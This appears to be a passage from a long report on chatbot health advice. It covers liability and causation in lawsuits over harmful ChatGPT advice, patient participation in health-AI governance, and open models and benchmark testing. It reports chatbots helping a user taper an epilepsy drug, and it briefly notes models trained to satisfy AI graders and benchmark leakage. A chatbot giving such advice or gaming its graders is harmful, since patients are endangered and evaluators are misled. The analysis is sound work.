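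The strongest results come from diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Generalist physicians and the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

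MAI-DxO asks for the information it needs, so it avoids one of the failures in the Oxford conversations. It will also make it harder for a company to argue that a chatbot can't be expected to ask questions, and harder for a plaintiff to argue that chatbots should never discuss a diagnosis. But a high score on simulated cases doesn't show that people will be safe using such a system at home. In a simulated case, the system can get test results by requesting them, whereas a person at home can't order a scan and may, like Wan, have reasons to hide things. Simulated cases also usually end with the diagnosis, but Wan had known hers since she was 14, and the mistake that mattered was about what to do next.

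When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models playing patients, the chatbots scored better than they had with real people. The simulated results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle, and exam scores were no better at predicting this. In several scenarios, a model answered over 80% of the related exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

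Putting a doctor between the AI and the patient may not fix this. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians who had a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Doctors, too, can fail to get a good answer from a chatbot or not believe it when they do. A clinician's signature on an AI recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of safety than is usually assumed in law.

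None of these tests reproduces the long conversations that the lawsuits describe. Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that 15 language models did 39% worse on average when a user revealed a task over several messages instead of all at once. The tasks were not medical, and the conversations were very short compared with Wan's 270,000 messages. Wan also wrote in Chinese, and DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots' health answers are substantially less accurate in other languages than in English.

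### Proof about one person

A court has to decide what happened to one patient, which it can't learn from an error rate. In California, jurors ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it generally wasn't if the same harm would have happened without that conduct. Suppose a man with asthma dies after a chatbot tells him to see a doctor tomorrow. His family has to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital that night, and that the hospital would probably have saved him. The Mount Sinai test would help them show that the advice was bad, but it wouldn't help them prove either of these points.

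An existing illness makes the question harder because it often explains both the conversation and the injury. Tech Justice Law's complaint quotes ChatGPT telling Winters that his "recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future". This quote ties the advice closely to the immobility his doctors blamed for the clots. OpenAI can still argue that Winters, who had dizzy spells, might have spent much of the summer in a chair without encouragement.

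### Whether the taper caused Wan's death

The medical examiner's finding of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) does not establish whether the taper caused her death. Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had stayed on 400 mg, so an expert would have to infer the answer from evidence about other patients.

If stopping a drug multiplies the risk of death by *R*, then, on average, the share of deaths after stopping that would not otherwise have happened at that time is

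(*R* − 1) / *R*.

This exceeds one half when *R* is more than 2. Some courts use that as a rough threshold when a plaintiff relies on statistics.

Published estimates of *R* are above 2. In 2008 Edward Faught and colleagues reported from US Medicaid records that people with epilepsy were about 3.3 times as likely to die in periods when they weren't taking their medicine regularly. That ratio gives a probability of 70%. But it includes deaths from all causes, and people who miss doses may differ in other ways, such as drinking more.

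Randomised trials avoid that problem. Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues pooled 112 trials in which people with poorly controlled epilepsy added either a new drug or a placebo to their existing treatment. The rate of definite or probable SUDEP was 0.9 per 1,000 person-years on effective doses of the new drugs and 6.9 on placebo, which gives a probability of 87%. Few patients died in either group, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The patients on placebo had also never taken the new drug, whereas Wan was coming off a drug, and withdrawal can itself trigger seizures.

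Wan's own records make the link more likely than these averages do. The drug had been working, episodes like her old seizures returned within days of the first reduction, and she died around the time her dose reached zero. Her father may be able to add evidence. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) begins with a heated phone call in early February during which she suddenly went silent. A seizure could have caused this, or the argument could simply have ended. The blood test helps but is imprecise, because drug levels can change after death and nobody found her for three days. Her parents seem likely to persuade a jury that the taper killed her.

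If a jury thought the taper had raised her risk by only 50%, the probability that it caused her death would be one in three. Her parents would then lose in California, where courts don't compensate a lost chance of survival. Washington courts allow such claims in malpractice cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court let a family sue over a late diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of surviving lung cancer from 39% to 25%. It isn't clear that this rule would cover a chatbot, but the possibility gives Wan's parents another reason to want a court to treat ChatGPT as a doctor and apply Washington law.

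### Whether ChatGPT caused the taper

The parents' case is weaker on this point. OpenAI can argue that Wan, who raised the idea herself, would have halved her tablets without any help or asked a different chatbot.

But the parents complain about how ChatGPT behaved, so a court should compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had behaved as a careful company would have made it behave, rather than if it hadn't existed. A bare refusal in January might well have achieved nothing. A reply that took her fear about the interviews seriously, and helped her ask Nicholas Poolos whether a slightly lower dose might help her speech, would have had a better chance. She had put up with the drug for about a year, and she had asked him about the antidepressant before acting on her own. She also said at least 158 times that the plan troubled her, so she had probably not made up her mind.

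Her parents' best argument probably concerns the weeks between January and her last days, when she was reporting symptoms, had doubts, and still had some lamotrigine in her blood. Good advice in January would almost certainly have come in time to prevent her death, but she might not have taken it. In her last days she was asking whether to restart the drug, so she would probably have listened, but it might have been too late. Because lamotrigine can cause a dangerous rash if someone goes straight back to a full dose after several days without it, a safe reply at that point would have sent her to a doctor or an emergency department that night, where staff could have watched her and used faster-acting drugs if she had a seizure.

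Jurors who decide the two questions separately could find for her parents even if the chance that both claims are true is below 50%. Suppose jurors think it 80% likely that the taper killed her and 60% likely that ChatGPT's conduct led to the taper. Each claim is more likely than not, so they would find for her parents, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 48%. Legal scholars have argued about this problem for decades, and courts mostly don't address it.

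Even if jurors found that ChatGPT was a cause of the harm, they would still have to divide the blame according to how reasonably each party acted. The research on overtrust is more relevant to that question than to causation.

### Who holds the conversation

People can debate Wan's doubts in this detail only because her messages are available. DeVerna and colleagues point out that when a chatbot gives harmful advice, usually no record exists outside the company's systems. A doctor's advice, by contrast, goes into a chart that the patient has a legal right to see.

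The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning wrote that they could never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide as a substitute for chloride. This showed his story was credible, but not what he had read or whether it came with a warning.

Users can usually export their conversations, and family members who know the password may find them on a laptop. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. Once someone sues, the company has to preserve the records it still has, and ArentFox Schiff advises developers to have procedures ready for saving conversation logs, training data and internal messages about safety. EU courts will be able to presume a defect if a company withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, there may be no company record.

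Even a complete log is limited evidence, because it shows what Wan typed but not which pills she swallowed. Both sides can also quote selectively from the 270,000 messages, some of which told her to trust her doctor. Jurors would do better to see all the messages from January and February than only the passages either side selects.

A log also can't show whether a reply was typical. Chatbots produce their answers partly at random, as the two opposite replies about the brain bleed suggest, so a dangerous reply could be a rare accident or the model's usual answer. To find out, an expert would have to run the same conversation many times on the same model, with the same stored memories and hidden instructions. That becomes difficult once the company has withdrawn the model. In the suit over Sam Nelson's overdose, Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led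 to Fatal Overdose* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the version involved is no longer available. OpenAI may still have a copy, though, and a judge could order the company to let experts test it. Winters has asked the court to have GPT-4o destroyed, which would remove the best means of checking claims like his.

DeVerna and colleagues would give users a right to see their own health conversations with an AI, and would have someone collect and investigate reports of harm, as already happens with drugs. These measures would help a doctor who needs to know what a patient has read, and might reveal a pattern of harm before anyone sued. They wouldn't prove that the AI caused the harm, because people who ask about seizures, for example, are more likely to have them anyway.

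### A trial that could separate the two

To settle whether the AI's answers or the way people use them causes more harm, researchers would need a randomised trial of people with real questions about their own medicines. One group would use the current chatbot. Another would use the same model, redesigned to ask for missing details before giving advice and to check that the user had understood. A third would use a more accurate model with the current design. With the participants' consent, researchers outside the company would track their prescriptions and hospital admissions for a year.

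If the redesign prevented more harm than the better model, the main problem would be how people and chatbots communicate, and courts should focus mainly on the design of the conversation. If the better model prevented more, they should focus on the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. If neither helped, the companies' argument about users who had already made up their minds would be much stronger. An ethics committee should accept the trial, since no participant would get a worse chatbot than the one already on sale.

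Such a trial would have to be large because serious harm is rare. If one user in 1,000 were seriously harmed in a year and the redesign halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university would struggle to recruit that many, but OpenAI could probably find enough volunteers within a week because tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health every day.

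## What patients can change when they sit on the bodies that govern health AI

Before a trial like that could start, somebody would have to decide what counts as serious harm. Researchers would probably count deaths and hospital admissions, since records show them. A person with epilepsy might add a seizure at home that makes her lose her driving licence. Patient advocates think people like her should help make this decision and others, such as when a chatbot may discuss doses and which faults its developer should fix first.

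Part of their argument is fairness. Melanoma Patient Network Europe, which has its own process for agreeing on positions on data and AI policy, points out that patients "carry the ultimate risk". Rules that are too strict also harm patients, so the uninsured man who runs out of lamotrigine on a Friday night deserves a say as much as someone a chatbot has harmed.

Advocates also argue that patients know things experts don't. Andrea Downing, who carries a gene mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer, co-founded the Light Collective, a patient-led US nonprofit, after she found ways outsiders could infiltrate the Facebook support groups she relied on. She told the podcast Tradeoffs that patients understand which outcomes matter and which harms their communities may face. This seems especially true when AI advises patients directly. OpenAI had physicians review ChatGPT's health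 answers, but a physician may not think to test what happens when a user is hiding her questions from her own physician, a test that people who have skipped doses without telling their doctors could have suggested.

By September 2026, *Nature* had published a piece titled *Put patients at the centre of medical AI governance*. How much patients could change on governing bodies depends on what powers they would have.

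### Consultation, advice, votes and vetoes

Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to bring back a model that subscribers miss, as it did with GPT-4o. If it consults patients, they answer a survey and may never learn what the company did with their answers. If it appoints them as advisers, they meet regularly, see some of the internal evidence and make a recommendation that the company can reject. If it gives them votes, they help make the decision, but two patients on a board of twelve will lose whenever the other ten vote against them. If it gives them a veto, they can keep the model off the market on their own.

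In 1969, the US policy analyst Sherry Arnstein drew up a ladder of citizen participation that classed consultation and advisory seats as tokenism when officials keep the sole right to decide. By that measure, nearly every arrangement for patients in health AI is tokenism. This is probably too harsh, because advisers sometimes change decisions they have no power to make, but it is a useful reason to ask who can overrule them.

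### Stanford's Patient Partner Panel

Stanford's hospital system has one of the best-documented arrangements, a panel of patients run by the Stanford HEAL-AI lab. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026), which has two panel members among its four authors, reports that the team recruited 14 patients, although the lab's *Patient Partner Panel* page describes 10 who joined in autumn 2024. The patients came from the hospital's existing programme for patient and family volunteers. Some had worked in computer science for decades and others were new to AI. The lab pays them for their time and trained them in person in the basics of AI.

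The panel contributes to the ethical assessment in the hospital's review of proposed AI tools. Staff first interview the people proposing the tool, then eight to ten developers, clinicians and patient volunteers. Four panel members read a plain-English account of what the tool does, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff, then discuss it on a moderated video call. The ethics team drafts a report, all panel members can suggest changes, and a group of AI ethics experts checks it. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* gives a target of 30 days for the whole assessment.

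The report then goes to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to use the tool. The panel only advises, but it does so before the decision and sees the draft, which is more than most consultations offer.

According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the news site STAT found that patients were reshaping decisions on subjects including alert fatigue (the tendency of staff to ignore warnings when software produces too many), missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. The lab also says its assessments have sometimes helped the hospital turn a tool down. It's hard to credit the patient panel with any particular refusal, because each report combines the views of patients, clinicians, developers and ethicists.

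After a year, Mello and colleagues judged that patients had given useful advice without slowing the assessments. The programme was their own, so an outside comparison with assessments done without patients would be stronger evidence. The lab publishes some of its reports, including one on software that drafts notes of clinic visits, so other hospitals can see what kind of advice it gives.

Mayo Clinic has a similar board of patients and community members. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes how staff bring projects to the board, which has written its own list of points to assess. In Britain, Understanding Patient Data has published an account by two NHS patients who sit on the committee that oversees AI proposals at the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare. They serve alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts, rather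 than advising the committee from outside.

### The Light Collective's seven rights

Downing's group wants patients to have more power than a hospital panel gives them. In March 2024 it published *AI Rights for Patients*. Most of the paper's co-authors were people of colour from advocacy organisations. The table is based on Heath's summary in *Patient advocates explore a patient bill of rights for AI*.

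| Right | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Patient-led governance | Patients help design AI and write the rules for it |
| Independent duty to patients | Those who design and use AI owe loyalty to patients |
| Transparency | Patients learn how AI uses their data, when advice comes from an algorithm, and what evidence supports it |
| Self-determination | Patients can opt out of AI decisions or appeal against them |
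| Identity, privacy and security | Patients learn about cyber risks and breaches |
| Right of action | Patients harmed by AI have a legally enforceable remedy |
| Shared benefit | Patient communities share in what their data helps to create |

The right to opt out is close to a veto, but only over a person's own care. Wan already had that choice, since nobody made her use ChatGPT. Patient-led governance would let patients shape what the chatbot does for everyone. Downing takes it to mean writing the rules jointly from the start, with power truly shared, and the Light Collective wants an independent patient-led body to oversee health AI. Downing wants the seven rights to become binding law or standard practice, though she told Tradeoffs that she didn't have all the answers on how to put them into effect. The hardest detail to settle may be what happens when patients and a company disagree.

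The independent duty would do more for someone in Wan's position than a seat on a committee. Heath compares it to the physician's oath and calls it a fiduciary incentive. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has to put the interests of the person they serve ahead of their own. If OpenAI owed its users that duty, it could not use revenue to justify a feature that keeps people chatting but makes medical advice less safe. Wan's parents could then argue that OpenAI was disloyal as well as careless.

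Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a similar proposal for social media companies in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and can't put users first when users' interests conflict with the company's. A statute could settle which duty comes first, but without one a promise of loyalty to patients might be little more than advertising. The duty would also need limits, because even a loyal adviser can't know what is best for a patient who conceals symptoms.

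### A consortium for consumer health AI

*Towards a Multi-Stakeholder process for developing responsible AI governance in consumer health* (Rozenblit, Price and colleagues, 2025) addresses consumer tools, whereas Stanford's panel and the Light Collective's list were not designed mainly for chatbots that people use at home. The paper draws on four months of discussions with nearly 200 participants, and Dave deBronkart of the #PatientsUseAI campaign co-wrote it.

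They recommend starting with a Health AI Consumer Consortium that would represent patients and try to align the interests of the other parties. A related paper, *Toward responsible AI governance*, also proposes voluntary accreditation and certification, and pilots of standards that vary with a tool's risk. Under such standards, an app that explains cholesterol would presumably face less demanding tests than one that suggests how to stop taking an epilepsy drug.

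The participants also said governance should be adaptable and transparent, strengthen patients' own ability to act, and stay narrow in scope. Rozenblit and colleagues worry about general principles being misapplied to particular uses, and about people "providing answers before agreeing on the questions". A narrow scope is sensible because a consortium that began with a single question, such as when a chatbot should refuse to write a tapering schedule, might finish within months. One that tried to govern all consumer health AI could easily spend years on definitions.

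The weakness is that certification would be voluntary. A company with a safe product would have reason to apply, but OpenAI already has a vast number of users asking about health without certification. The consortium could put little pressure on a company that size unless a regulator, an app store or an insurer required certification.

### Seats at regulators and industry coalitions

Regulators have long included patients as members, mostly on bodies that oversee medicines. The European Medicines Agency's drug safety committee includes a patient representative who can vote. The FDA's Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, made up entirely of patients, caregivers and their representatives, discussed AI in medical devices in October 2020, but it could only advise. The EU's AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society but reserves no seat for patients.

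In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission on health AI in 2025 and made Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, its deputy chair. Patients' groups could also answer a call for evidence, and the Patients Association replied with a survey in which only 10% of patients said anyone had told them about AI in their care, according to Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026). In September, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out the commission's recommendations for future rules.

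Industry coalitions come closer to covering the health advice that AI gives people directly. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together hospitals, technology companies and others to write voluntary guidance. Bioethics Today's *Building Consensus for Responsible AI in Healthcare* lists patient advocates among the more than 60 experts who deliberated over CHAI's main guide. According to CHAI's *Use Case Work Groups*, one group worked during 2025 on chatbots that give general health advice. It planned ways to test them and a consumer label modelled on food nutrition labels. But CHAI defined these chatbots as giving "non-clinical" information, so the guidance may not cover a schedule for stopping lamotrigine. The National Health Council, an umbrella group for US patient organisations, also co-leads a workgroup on direct-to-consumer tools.

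### Patients inside the companies

Donna Cryer, a lawyer and founder of the Global Liver Institute, wants patients in senior management. In The Next Web's *Why healthcare's AI future requires patient leadership*, she argues that hospitals, insurers and drug companies should each appoint a Chief Patient Officer who helps set strategy and make decisions about AI. She also wants these organizations to judge AI by whether patients get better care, rather than mainly by operational savings. An executive sees plans much earlier than an outside panel and can object before the organization has spent much money on them.

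But the title doesn't guarantee that the person holding it is a patient. When the drug company Sanofi created the post of Chief Patient Officer in 2014, it appointed Anne Beal, a paediatrician with a career in health policy. She may have done the job well, but Cryer's argument is about lived experience, which a company "can't train". A Chief Patient Officer also answers to the chief executive, who can overrule or dismiss them. The post would work better alongside an outside body than as a replacement for one.

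OpenAI seems to rely on professionals for advice on health. In October 2025 it announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and it introduced every member as a researcher or health professional. OpenAI did not appoint them to represent patients, though some have surely been seriously ill.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave, and had changed parts of its rules, the Model Spec, as a result. This was a consultation in which OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, and the respondents did not take part as patients.

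### The gap around direct advice

Wan was a patient at UW Medicine when she used ChatGPT to stop taking her drug. Even an exact copy of Stanford's panel at that hospital would not have reviewed ChatGPT, because no one there had proposed using it.

| Body | Patients' power | Reach over direct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | Advise the committee that decides | None |
| European drug safety committee | One patient representative votes | None, since it covers medicines |
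| CHAI | Patient advocates help write guidance | Some, but companies can ignore it |
| Proposed consumer consortium | Would represent patients | Broad in aim, voluntary in effect |
| OpenAI's well-being council | No appointed patient representative | Advises the company itself |

Patients have the most influence over tools that a hospital or regulator is already responsible for. They have the least formal power over the developer of a general chatbot, which is the only organisation that could change every answer the chatbot gives. *Mapping AI regulation in health care* found a similar pattern in public policy, where governments and other bodies had, as of January 2026, mostly issued advisory documents and demands for transparency and created few new rights for individuals.

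A hospital panel could still help indirectly by pressing the hospital to ask about chatbots at intake and helping write the question so that patients would answer honestly. *SOMA*, a proposed framework for preventive health AI, suggests that clinical governance bodies may need ways to assess the consumer systems their patients use. A hospital might test a popular chatbot on questions about its patients' medicines and publish the results. OpenAI wouldn't have to act on the results, but neurologists could show them to patients.

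### Objections to patient members

Companies can invite a patient just for show. Downing recalls being the only patient on panels and being expected to speak for everyone, and says that some early groups writing codes of conduct refused to admit her colleagues. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* argues that researchers and technologists usually hold more power than the patients they invite, and that patients often lack the resources to take part properly. Pay, training and early access to drafts, as at Stanford, address some of these problems, but a company can still ignore patients' advice and then tell a jury that patients helped design its product.

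Many disputed choices about health AI are not technical, so patients can help make them even if, as some critics complain, they can't follow the technical material or audit a model's code. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate overnight. At one setting, the warning software catches 18 of them and wakes 180 other patients unnecessarily. At another, it catches 14 and wakes 40 others. A data scientist can supply these figures, but they don't settle whether catching four more patients is worth waking 140 more unnecessarily. Stanford's panel discusses this sort of question.

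Patients can also help design health AI. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which 11 people with heart failure received online training and then attended a two-day workshop on software that predicts whether someone can safely leave the emergency department. Two groups, working separately, each turned the tool for clinicians into one for patients. They wanted it to explain risk in words and suggest what to do about it, rather than give a number. They also wanted it to withhold predictions it couldn't make reliably, which would have helped Wan when she described losing time. A design that patients like still has to be tested for safety.

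Volunteers are rarely typical patients. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which concerns Singapore, warns that recruiting from advocacy groups favours people who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already have good access to care. This is a serious flaw when AI advises patients directly, because a panel recruited through a hospital leaves out people who ask a chatbot because they have no doctor, and one that meets in English would miss problems that arise only in Chinese. A patient body could choose some members by lot from a chatbot's users, as courts choose jurors, and pay for interpreters and carers. It would still struggle to include people who have several seizures a day, so it should also interview some of them at home.

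The objection about money is harder to answer. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues found that at least 83% of 104 large US patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Funding doesn't prove that a company controls a group, but it can affect which causes get attention. The FDA rejected flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, before approving it in 2015. In between, a campaign called Even the Score, funded partly by the drug's maker, accused the agency of sexism for the rejection.

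AI money could create the same problem. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion to two causes, one of which is health. Many patient groups would have good reason to apply, and those that did might hesitate to criticise ChatGPT. In the research reviewed by *Consumer opinion on the use of machine learning in healthcare settings*, members of the public wanted patients on governing boards but objected to a role for anyone who could profit.

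Disclosure is the minimum remedy. A better one would be to pay members from a levy that companies can't withdraw, and to bar anyone whose group receives a company's money from voting on that company's products. Patient groups can sometimes avoid industry money, at least for one project. The European Patients' Forum, for example, ran its AI training project with money from a fund backed by charitable foundations. Stanford's hospital helps fund the panel that reviews the hospital's own tools. This is a milder conflict, and publishing every report would make it easier to detect.

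### Whether patient involvement has changed decisions before

The best test of what patients can change is a randomised trial in Quebec. Antoine Boivin and colleagues (2014) had health professionals in six communities set priorities for improving the care of chronic illness, working with patients in some communities and alone in the others. The professionals working alone favoured the technical quality of treatment for single diseases, while the mixed groups gave more weight to access, support for self-care and patients' part in decisions. Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%. The trial shows that patients can change what a group decides to work on, but not that this improved anyone's health.

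Some evidence from drug regulation suggests that patients can change individual decisions. Staff of the European Medicines Agency reviewed cases from 2017 to 2020 in which patients had joined talks with companies about planned drug trials. In about a fifth of these cases, the patients' input led to a change in the recommended plan. The agency was assessing its own scheme, but the figure is believable because it is neither negligible nor suspiciously high.

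Valproate, an effective epilepsy drug, can seriously harm a baby if a woman takes it while pregnant. In September 2017 the European Medicines Agency held its first public hearing, at which affected families described how poorly they had been warned. The following year the agency restricted the drug's use and required a warning on the packet and a card for pharmacists to discuss with patients. The scientific evidence might have led to restrictions anyway, but the families' accounts were directly relevant to how the warnings had failed. The families were only consulted, but that seems to have been enough because the agency could impose its decision on the manufacturers.

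### Powers that a patient body would need

No equivalent authority backs a patient panel for chatbots, so the panel would need some powers of its own. A veto over new models is probably the wrong one, since it would let a dozen people who disliked one feature keep millions from using a safer version. Three narrower powers would do more good.

The first is access to incident data, meaning reports of harm and the company's own findings about dangerous answers. Without it, members can discuss only the cases that reach the newspapers. *Participation is the medicine for AI healthcare* argues for participation in reporting harm, responding to incidents and seeking remedies, as well as in design. Because health conversations are very private, members should normally see summaries, and read full conversations only with the consent of the user or the family.

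The body also needs the right to publish its advice without the company's approval. Members could keep personal details and trade secrets confidential, but a company that could suppress a critical report would improve its reputation by having a patient panel without facing the panel's criticism in public.

Finally, the company should have to respond in writing by a fixed date, accepting each recommendation or explaining why not. English coroners can already require a response like this, though they can't force anyone to act. When an inquest reveals a continuing danger, the coroner writes to whoever can reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to say what they will do or why they will do nothing.

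Suppose a patient body had written to OpenAI on 1 September 2025, days after the company admitted its problem with long conversations, and recommended that GPT-4o stop producing schedules for coming off anti-seizure drugs. A reply would have been due by 27 October, more than two months before Wan began her taper. If OpenAI had refused, her parents could have used the refusal as evidence that the company knew of the danger and had considered a specific way to reduce it.

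Congress could give a patient body these powers by law. Without waiting for Congress, the states suing OpenAI could ask for such a body as a term of any settlement, with a court to enforce the deadlines.

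## What open code, open models and public tests can verify

If OpenAI had written back to that patient body in October 2025 to say it had fixed the problem, the members could have asked ChatGPT some questions, but they couldn't have examined the model, its hidden instructions or the tests OpenAI said it had passed. Many patients and researchers think outsiders can hold a health AI to account only if they can examine it. They want independent verification, in which people the developer doesn't control check its claims.

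Doctors who treat diabetes have made the same argument about much simpler software. In *The First Regulatory Clearance of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023) object to companies keeping their insulin-dosing algorithms as trade secrets when those algorithms make life-and-death decisions.

### What can be open

A company can open one part of a system and keep the rest secret, so it matters which part it has opened.

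| What is open | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | The app's filters, warnings and standing instructions | How the model will answer |
| Model weights, the trained numbers that produce the answers | How one fixed version answers, and what happens inside it | What it learned from, and what a company's app adds |
| Training data | Errors, gaps and leaked test questions | How the model will answer someone new |
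| Test questions | Whether the cases resemble real patients | Whether a developer trained on them |
| Evaluation code | Whether the scoring is fair and repeatable | Dangers the test leaves out |
| Incident records | Which harms people have reported | Unreported harms, and how often the advice was fine |

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's weights or the application code. With the weights, an expert working for Bowen Wan's parents could rerun her last conversations hundreds of times. The code would also let the expert see what the app added to those conversations.

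Most medical models called open are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data and code are public. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares what developers release, and only its own models are open on every point. Google's MedGemma-27B comes with its weights, under a licence with restrictions, but without its medical training data or training code. An outsider can therefore discover that such a model is wrong about lamotrigine but not which source caused the error. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) made its code public but withheld its weights because some of the training data came with restrictions.

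Access to a model's weights also allows checks that questioning the model cannot replace. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 open-weight models on local computers. The models' internal signals reflected how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, but the grades they gave when asked did not. A patient who asks a chatbot how strong the evidence is may therefore get a less accurate answer than a researcher could extract from the same model's internal signals.

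### Testing for one dangerous answer

Suppose an epilepsy charity wants to know whether a chatbot will help people stop taking a drug that is working. It first has to record the model's exact name, the date and the settings to identify the version it is testing. The charity can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, but it can test only the versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI still offers. The version that outside programmers can pay to use may behave differently from the ChatGPT app, which also draws on a user's stored memories.

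The charity then writes 30 cases with people who have epilepsy. The imaginary users leave out symptoms, distrust their neurologists or write in Chinese, and some mention the drug only after fifty messages. A few should have a good reason to taper, like the uninsured man with ten tablets left, so that a chatbot can't get a perfect score by refusing everybody.

The test runs each case ten times, for 300 answers in all, because the same words can produce different answers. Two neurologists grade every answer against criteria they wrote beforehand, without knowing which chatbot or version produced it. A third settles their disagreements.

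The charity publishes the cases, the answers, the grades and, most importantly, the failures. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) is a good example of this approach. It put 50 medical cases to leading models ten times each, recorded the model identifiers and access dates, and released the code and the raw text of all 6,000 answers, so readers can check its conclusions against what the models wrote.

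Whenever the company changes the model, the charity reruns the test.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose the chatbot passes all 300 runs. If it gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A chatbot that fails once in every 100 answers would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty (for *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, 0.99^300 is about 4.9%). By the usual 95% standard, the charity can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. If a million people a year asked such questions, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers.

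If a system has no failures in *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the charity would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Even the 1% figure is too optimistic if failures cluster, because ten runs of one case aren't ten independent tests. Failures clustered in Ramaswamy and colleagues' results for ChatGPT Health, where one asthma scenario produced most of the missed emergencies. If a chatbot reliably handles some kinds of case and reliably fails others, the charity has in effect run only 30 tests, and the chatbot could pass them all and still fail on nearly 10% of the kinds of case that patients bring. The charity would learn more about the overall failure rate by running 300 different cases once each. Repeats can help show whether a particular failure was a fluke, but ten are few even for that, since they would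 miss a one-in-100 failure about 90% of the time.

The same caution applies after an update. Three failures in the new version and none in the old don't prove that the new one is less safe. If both were equally safe, three failures would all occur in the new version about one time in eight. The charity should run more cases before it accuses anyone.

### Public health benchmarks

A neurologist who spends five minutes on each answer would need 25 hours to grade 300 answers and 2,500 hours to grade 30,000. Large public tests, known as benchmarks, therefore mostly use another AI model to grade the answers.

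The best-known public test is OpenAI's HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues released in May 2025 with its questions and scoring code. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write criteria for what a good reply to each should include or avoid. A 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, while o3, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 60%. So eight months before Wan began her taper, OpenAI had published evidence that GPT-4o was far behind its newer models on health questions. A reply can lose points for leaving out something minor, so the score isn't a percentage of safe answers. In 2026 a companion test, HealthBench Professional, added real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot.

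Older benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Those questions have been public since 2020, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. This is a problem for open testing, because outsiders need to see the questions to judge whether they are fair, but developers can train on questions that are public. The charity could publish each year's cases after using them and write new ones for the next round.

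*HealthBench* reports that its AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This average agreement is reassuring, but a grader that works through a list of criteria may not penalise an invented claim that the list does not cover. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) treats such hallucinations as evidence of blind spots in medical AI tests. Developers have also begun to use similar criteria as rewards in training, as in *Health-SCORE* (2026). This may well improve the answers, but it also trains the model to satisfy the grader, so the score becomes weaker evidence about anything the criteria omit. Clinicians should at least read a random sample of the answers and every answer the grader marks as dangerous.

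### Open medical models

The newest open medical model is MedGemma 2, which Google released on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google trained it to interpret health records and medical literature. A hospital could run it without sending patients' records to another company, and could keep using the version it had tested indefinitely.

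Tests of the first MedGemma give some idea of what medical training adds. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedGemma beat the general model it was built on by 2.6–10% on questions about medical images and by 15.5–18.1% at classifying findings on chest X-rays. Both tasks involve interpreting images, which is very different from talking to someone about stopping a medicine.

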